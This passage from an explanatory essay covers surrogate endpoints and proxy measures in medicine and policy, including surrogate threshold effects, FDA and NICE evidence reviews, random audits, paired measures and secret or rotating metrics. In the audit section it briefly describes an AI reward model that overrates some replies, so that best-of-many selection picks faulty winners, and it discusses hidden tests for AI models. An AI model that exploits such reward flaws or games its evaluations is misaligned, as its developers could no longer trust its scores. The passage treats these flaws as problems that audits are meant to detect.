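Molenberghs and colleagues also object to the second criterion because it excludes trials in which the treatment had no clear effect, even though a drug that changes neither the marker nor the death rate provides some evidence in the marker's favour. Prentice himself was among those who thought the criteria too strict for real situations.

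Markers can also miss a benefit. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) cites a trial of gamma interferon in chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder in which white blood cells struggle to kill bacteria. The drug had no measurable effect on bacterial killing, but treated patients had about a third as many serious infections, so a company relying on the laboratory test would have dropped a useful drug.

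### Comparing effects across trials

A single trial shows how one treatment affected the marker and the clinical endpoint. With many trials, statisticians can check whether the treatments that changed the marker most also helped patients most. They plot each trial's effect on the endpoint against its effect on the marker and fit a line through the points.

Showing that patients with better markers live longer is different from showing that treatments that improve the marker also extend survival. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (Wheaton and Bujkiewicz, 2025) describes an appraisal of the lung-cancer drug nivolumab with both kinds of evidence. Patients with no cancer left in the tissue that surgeons removed later died at about half the rate of other patients. Similarly, patients in CAST whose extra beats were easy to suppress lived longer, whether or not the drugs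 helped them. The appraisal also reported that, across trials, treatment effects on the time until the cancer came back or got worse correlated strongly (0.86) with effects on survival. This second kind of result is much better evidence of whether a marker can stand in for survival.

A high correlation still doesn't tell a regulator how large a change in the marker is large enough. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical number, the smallest effect on the marker that predicts a benefit greater than zero. Suppose that past trials of cancer drugs give this line, where both quantities are in months:

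predicted gain in survival = 0.8 × delay in tumour growth − 0.4

The trials don't lie exactly on the line, so a prediction for a new drug has a margin of error, here 2 months either way.

| Delay in tumour growth | Predicted gain in survival | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4 months | −1.6 to 2.4 |
| 2 months | 1.2 months | −0.8 to 3.2 |
| 3 months | 2.0 months | 0 to 4.0 |
| 5 months | 3.6 months | 1.6 to 5.6 |

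The threshold is a delay of 3 months, where the bottom of the range reaches zero. A drug that delays growth by 2 months will probably lengthen survival but could plausibly shorten it. If the results of past trials had been more scattered and the margin were 4 months, the threshold would rise to 5.5 months. A new trial also measures the delay imprecisely, so a cautious regulator would want the lower end of the delay's confidence interval to exceed the threshold.

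British appraisers used the method to assess pembrolizumab given after melanoma surgery. The threshold was a 23% reduction in the rate of recurrence or death, and the drug achieved 43%. The method can also provide evidence against using a marker. In 2013, the GASTRIC collaboration analysed 20 trials with 4,069 patients with advanced stomach cancer. It found only a moderate correlation between effects on tumour progression and effects on survival, and could not validate progression as a surrogate.

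Netflix has tested a similar approach on its own products. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) cites a study of 200 Netflix experiments, which tried out changes on randomly chosen users. Predictions from the first 14 days agreed with the 63-day results 95% of the time, but only 79% of the changes that the predictions recommended launching were worth launching.

Companies can run hundreds of such experiments, while a field of medicine may have only a few completed trials. The first drug of a new kind has none, and a line fitted to older drugs can't reveal a harm that only the new one causes. Regulators approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in 1999 and 2000 because it lowered blood sugar. According to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, pooled trials and a six-year trial of 4,447 patients later found no reduction in cardiovascular risk and more hospital stays for heart failure. The drug left the European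 market in 2010.

### How often anyone has checked

The FDA publishes a table of surrogate endpoints that companies may use to win approval. The agency first published the table in 2018 and updates it every six months, and it covers more than 100 combinations of disease and patient group (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022, *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints*).

In a 2024 JAMA review, Joshua Wallach and colleagues examined the evidence for 37 surrogate markers used in 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of the markers, they found no published meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several trials) linking effects on the marker to effects on any clinical outcome, according to *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints* (Jordan, 2024).

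*Using surrogate markers for disease*, a physician's blog post about the review, adds that 17 of those 22 were listed as suitable for traditional approval. According to the post, the FDA has said that traditional approval requires at least this kind of pooled evidence. Even for LDL cholesterol, only one of 11 meta-analyses provided strong evidence, and it covered statin trials.

The 22 markers aren't necessarily bad. Some are close to direct measures of the problem, such as blood calcium for people who have too much of it and carbon monoxide in the breath of smokers. The FDA may also have seen unpublished trial data. But the list also includes lung function in asthma, where the effect on a patient's life is less obvious, and doctors can't tell from the public table which markers have been tested and which simply seem sensible. Wallach wants the FDA to add a summary of the evidence for each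 marker.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether drugs are worth their price for England and Wales, so its appraisers want to know how much longer patients will live. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz read 47 of NICE's cancer appraisals from February 2022 to May 2023 and found that 18 used surrogate endpoints. Those 18 proposed 37 surrogates, supported by very different kinds of evidence.

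| Best evidence offered | Surrogates |
|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 11 |
| Observational studies | 7 |
| Clinical opinion | 12 |
| None | 7 |

The appraisals reported a measure of association for only six of the 37, and used the effect on the surrogate to calculate the expected effect on the final outcome for only two. These counts somewhat understate the evidence, because several appraisals cited papers that contained the missing figures. NICE still recommended 15 of the 18 drugs for routine use and two more for use through a special cancer fund.

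One of the two calculations was for trastuzumab deruxtecan, a breast-cancer drug. The company estimated that 5 extra months without progression would add about 8.7 months of life, and 20 months would add 35. The drug had delayed progression by 17.9 months, which by the same estimate would add about 31 months of life. Few drugs delay progression by that long, so there were probably few past trials that could test the estimate for such long delays. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the link between delayed progression and survival may fail at such extreme values.

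Regulators can make up for weak evidence by requiring a confirmatory trial. They do this after accelerated approval, but rarely after traditional approval. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2024), in *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*, studied drugs that the FDA had expedited because early results looked unusually promising. The FDA gave 61 of these drugs traditional approval on surrogate endpoints alone, and required a further study of effectiveness for only four. Ten of the 61 relied on markers that weren't in the FDA's table of surrogate endpoints for any disease.

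Surrogates also seem to make treatments look better than they are. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* cites an estimate that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overstate benefits by more than 40%. The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval that goes down to 5%.

People also have to agree on what to check a proxy against before they can check it. Ciani, Manyara and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for the definition and interpretation*, asked patients, doctors, researchers and others to classify the main outcomes of real trials. They disagreed about which were surrogates. Patients and the experts who advise on paying for treatments seemed more likely than doctors and regulators to call an outcome a surrogate. The dementia scale in the lecanemab trial, for example, measures something patients and families notice, but it can also stand in for later disability or death. A regulator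 who accepts the scale as the final outcome will consider the benefit confirmed, while someone who cares mainly about how long patients can live at home will want more evidence.

### Checking a label before training

Developers of prediction software can ask similar questions about a label's construct validity, which is how well it captures the idea it is supposed to represent. Psychologists developed the concept for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, and medical need is much the same. A good label for medical need should agree with other measures of need and shouldn't depend on anything unrelated to it.

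Health-care spending does fairly well on the first test, since sicker patients generally cost more, but it fails the second because equally ill patients cost different amounts depending on their race. Checking the Allegheny score against hospital injury records is a test of the first kind, so it can't show that the score is free of irrelevant influences, such as a family's use of public clinics.

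These checks are fairly cheap if a hospital can link its records to blood tests or ask doctors to assess a few hundred patients. They can mislead if both measures share a fault. For example, spending and recorded diagnoses both depend on seeing a doctor, so a patient who never goes to the clinic will look healthy on both.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a method that doesn't require a second measure of need. It uses an autoencoder, a program that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. The researchers train the program on increasingly large samples from each group and use how quickly its errors shrink to estimate how much data it needs to learn what that group's patients look like. If a label marks both Black and White patients as high-risk but the program needs much more data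 to learn one group than the other, the label may be picking out different kinds of patients in the two groups.

They tried this on the health-cost data from the Obermeyer study, using 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White. Among patients whom a total-cost label marked as high-risk, the gap between the groups was 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, which means one group needed about 39% more data than the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The AEquity results therefore support using chronic conditions, the label that Obermeyer's team had already found to be fairer.

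The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew the answer in advance, and they haven't shown that a hospital would choose better labels with AEquity than without it. The method also checks whether selected patients resemble each other across groups, not whether they need care. A label that overlooked depression equally in both groups could therefore pass, while a good label could fail if the groups are sick in different ways.

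The same problem arises in the researchers' test of AEquity on a national health survey. AEquity measured a smaller gap between Black and White people when the label was death within five years than when it was death within one year. But a hospice trying to find people in their last months still needs a one-year label, even though the gap is larger.

### Measures in pairs

Once a proxy is in use, people may start to game it. One defence is to pair it with a second measure that should get worse if they do. Manheim suggests imagining in advance how someone could cheat, which he calls pre-gaming. His example is a company that pays its staff for sales. If the staff become too pushy, fewer customers will come back, so the company should also track repeat sales.

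American emergency departments report the share of patients who leave before a clinician sees them. *When Metrics Replace Values* (Chhabra, 2026) describes how some departments lower this share by putting a clinician in the waiting room or at triage. Patients then count as seen after a brief evaluation, and most go back to waiting. The numbers below are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
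| Patients who arrive | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leave before a clinician sees them | 80 | 20 |
| Leave after a brief evaluation, before treatment | 10 | 70 |
| Stay for treatment | 910 | 910 |

The reported figure falls from 8% to 2%, although the number of patients treated does not rise. Reporting it alongside the share who stay for treatment would show this. Readers would still have to interpret the two figures, because some of the 70 may have gone home properly reassured. Chhabra acknowledges that a change that looks like gaming can also help patients.

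The second measure takes little extra work if the hospital already collects the data. But adding measures doesn't help if people can cheat on all of them in the same way. As Manheim points out, testing pupils in more subjects won't stop them from copying. It is therefore better if the second measure is recorded by someone other than whoever reports the first. For example, a pharmacy's records, rather than the insurer's, can show whether treatment followed a diagnosis. It also helps if no money depends on the second measure, so that nobody has a financial reason to manipulate it.

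England tried something like this with the indicators it introduced in 2011, but kept the financial pressure on the four-hour limit. Kelman and Friedman ran a similar test when they looked for side effects across English hospital trusts. But a pair of measures catches a problem only if someone has thought of it and looks where it occurs.

### Random audits

An audit compares a sample of records with more reliable evidence. An auditor could check recorded waiting times against ambulance logs or phone patients the next day. Doctors could grade some of a chatbot's replies to check its reward scores. Random selection matters because staff who know which records the auditor will check can correct those and falsify the rest.

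A surprisingly small sample can reveal that a problem exists. If 2% of records are false, each randomly chosen record has a 98% chance of being sound. The chance that 150 checks find at least one false record is:

1 − 0.98^150 = 0.95

| Share of records that are false | Chance that 150 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.95% | 59 |
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
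| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the number of records, so 150 checks are about as informative for a hospital with 200,000 visits a year as for one with 20,000. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every false record. If the auditor recognises only half of them, a false rate of 2% is as hard to detect as a rate of 1% would otherwise be, and the chance of finding at least one false record drops to 78%.

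Finding a false record is much easier than measuring how common false records are. An auditor who finds three false records in a random sample of 150 would estimate a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 5.7%. This estimate may justify a closer look, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much a hospital should repay.

Auditors can save effort by focusing on the records that staff have most reason to falsify. Suppose all the false waiting times are in the tenth of records just under the four-hour limit, and one in five of those records is false. An auditor who checks 14 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. But this audit would miss staff who falsely record waits of two hours, so it is sensible to keep checking some records from the whole range.

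In AI training, it is essential to concentrate the checks on the replies that score highest. The reward model in the earlier example wrongly gave a 10 to one reply in 10,000, so an audit of 150 random replies would have only a 1.5% chance of finding such a reply. But when the developers choose the best of 100,000 replies, the winner is almost always faulty, and a person who read a few winners would notice the problem immediately.

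Random audits are an established practice, and Medicare's audits of diagnosis codes have found many overpayments. But an audit that only checks whether the records are true would have found nothing wrong in CAST, where the heart recordings were accurate, or with an insurer whose extra codes are all correct. To detect these problems, an auditor has to check the condition itself, by finding out whether patients survived or what their care cost.

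### Checks within subgroups

A proxy can work on average and fail for some people, so it makes sense to check it separately in each group. Amudala proposes a framework called PROXIMA that does this for technology companies. It gives each proxy a score from 0 to 1 based on past experiments:

score = 0.6 × C + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × (1 − F)

C is the correlation between a change's effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome, rescaled so that a correlation of zero becomes 0.5. D is how often the two effects are in the same direction. F, the fragility rate, is the share of subgroups in which the effect on the proxy is in the opposite direction to the overall effect on the outcome.

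Amudala tested the framework on 80 simulated experiments, 50 split from advertising trial data and 30 from video app data. The best proxies scored 0.80 for advertising and 0.62 for video, where the fragility rate was 68%. Decisions based on these proxies were right about 98% of the time.

The right decision was to launch the change in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of the 30 video ones, so always launching would have done just as well. Amudala reports that choosing the proxy by plain correlation also led to the same decisions. The test therefore provides no evidence that the framework improves decisions, and it included no health data.

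The fragility rate is also flawed because it compares the proxy in each subgroup with the outcome in the whole population. This would matter in medicine if a drug helped patients overall but not in every group.

| Group | Marker | Outcome | Does PROXIMA flag the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | Improves | Improves | No |
| Children | Improves | Worsens | No |
| Older adults | Worsens | Worsens | Yes |

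PROXIMA flags the older adults, for whom the marker's warning was correct, but not the children, for whom the marker was misleading. Amudala chose this comparison because a manager usually sees early results for each subgroup but has to make one decision for everyone. For a drug like voxelotor, which may harm only some of the patients whose haemoglobin it raises, researchers would have to compare the marker and the outcome within the same group.

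Checking a proxy within subgroups requires outcome data for every group, and small groups produce unreliable results. If the true effect in a group is only as large as its standard error (the typical size of the random error), the estimate will have the wrong sign about 16% of the time. A hospital that checks 20 such groups should expect about three false alarms, so it should treat an apparent failure as a reason to collect more data. Subgroup checks also can't detect a failure in a group that nobody defined.

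### Deciding in advance when to act

A warning is useful only if someone acts on it. People who have spent years building a measure may explain away the first bad result, so it helps to decide beforehand how to respond to specific results. CAST had a safety board that reviewed deaths during the trial, and AI developers can stop training when human ratings of the model's replies begin to fall.

A health ministry could adopt a similar rule for audits. Suppose it accepts honest mistakes in about 2% of recorded waiting times, and suspends a hospital's bonus if an audit of 150 records finds seven or more errors. A hospital with a true error rate of 2% has about a 3% chance of losing its bonus in a given year, while one with a rate of 6% has about an 80% chance. Over ten years, the honest hospital has a 28% chance of losing its bonus at least once. A fairer rule would follow a failed audit with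 a larger one, and penalize the hospital only if the second audit confirms the problem.

A measure that replaces a failed one can fail too. Manheim notes that using a new data source can delay gaming, but its weaknesses will also be less familiar. Using the old and new measures together for a time would show whether an apparent improvement is only a change in what is counted.

Another option is to reward people for reaching a fixed level instead of for the highest possible number. Manheim suggests this to reduce the pressure on a measure, but warns that it won't stop people from cheating to reach the level, as some English hospitals did to meet the four-hour limit. He adds that sometimes the best choice is to stop measuring, because the incentive does more harm than good.

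### Measures with an expiry date

Chhabra argues that health-care measures are hard to abandon because so much research, negotiation and money go into creating them. He proposes giving any measure tied to payment a set lifespan and regular reviews, after which officials can revise or retire it.

If a measure expires on a set date, its supporters have to show that it still works, whereas normally its critics have to prove that it has failed. Accelerated approval is less provisional, since a drug stays on the market until the FDA takes it off.

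An expiry date helps detect a failed proxy only if the review has fresh evidence about the condition, so someone has to pay for an audit or a study before the date arrives. Without that evidence, officials may renew the measure out of habit or drop one that was working. A measure with a five-year life can also do harm for nearly five years before anyone reviews it.

Hospitals might put less effort into a measure they expect to disappear. Friedman and Kelman's study of temporary incentives in English emergency departments is somewhat reassuring, because performance stayed better after the incentives ended. But the incentives were brief and the four-hour target remained afterwards, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the government retired the measure.

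Chhabra's article is an opinion piece and doesn't test the proposal. A health service could test it by giving the same measure different expiry dates in different regions, then comparing patients' outcomes.

### Secret and rotating measures

People can't easily game a measure they don't know about. Manheim discusses how an organisation can keep its measures secret, choose them after the work is done, or set their weights at random. He compares secret measures to an exam, where students know the subject but not the questions. Students who didn't know the subject wouldn't know what to study, so secrecy works when people still know what they're meant to achieve.

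Suppose a health service publishes six measures of emergency care and draws two of them by lottery at the end of each year to decide hospitals' bonuses. Moving staff around just to improve one figure will usually be wasted effort, because each measure has only a one-in-three chance of counting. A manager who improves care in ways that raise all six will benefit whichever two are drawn. The lottery doesn't stop a hospital that can falsify all six.

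The strongest objection to secret measures is that they are unfair. A doctor who loses pay because of a rule she couldn't see had no chance to follow it and can't easily show that someone applied it wrongly. Secrecy also gives power to whoever chooses the measures, who could pick ones that favour a friend's hospital. Manheim accepts that secret and random measures reduce fairness or the perception of it, and notes that the law sometimes requires transparency.

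The lottery partly answers the objection, because every hospital can see all six measures and the rules of the draw in advance. Manheim similarly recommends that when measures are chosen afterwards, the procedure should be published and an uninvolved third party should make the choice. But the lottery still treats equally good hospitals differently. If two hospitals each do better than the other on three of the measures, the draw may decide which one gets the bonus.

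Keeping a measure secret is easier to defend when the measure is used only to decide where to investigate. A regulator could use an unpublished check to select hospitals for an audit, then show each hospital the evidence and let it respond before imposing any penalty, which would have to follow published rules.

The objection that hidden tests are unfair is even weaker for AI systems. A developer can test a model on questions kept out of its training without treating the model unfairly. The developer may have grounds to complain if a hidden test decides whether it can sell the model, but an independent examiner could publish what the test covers and retire each set of questions after use.

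Secret measures also leak, because managers can often work out what they are from who gets rewarded, much as Allegheny's call workers tried to work out what raised a child's score. Manheim therefore thinks that secret measures work best when an organisation uses each one once and then changes it, as schools do with exams. Frequent changes make it harder to compare one year with the next, so a health service that rotates its measures would still need at least one stable record of what happens to patients, such as deaths within 30 days.
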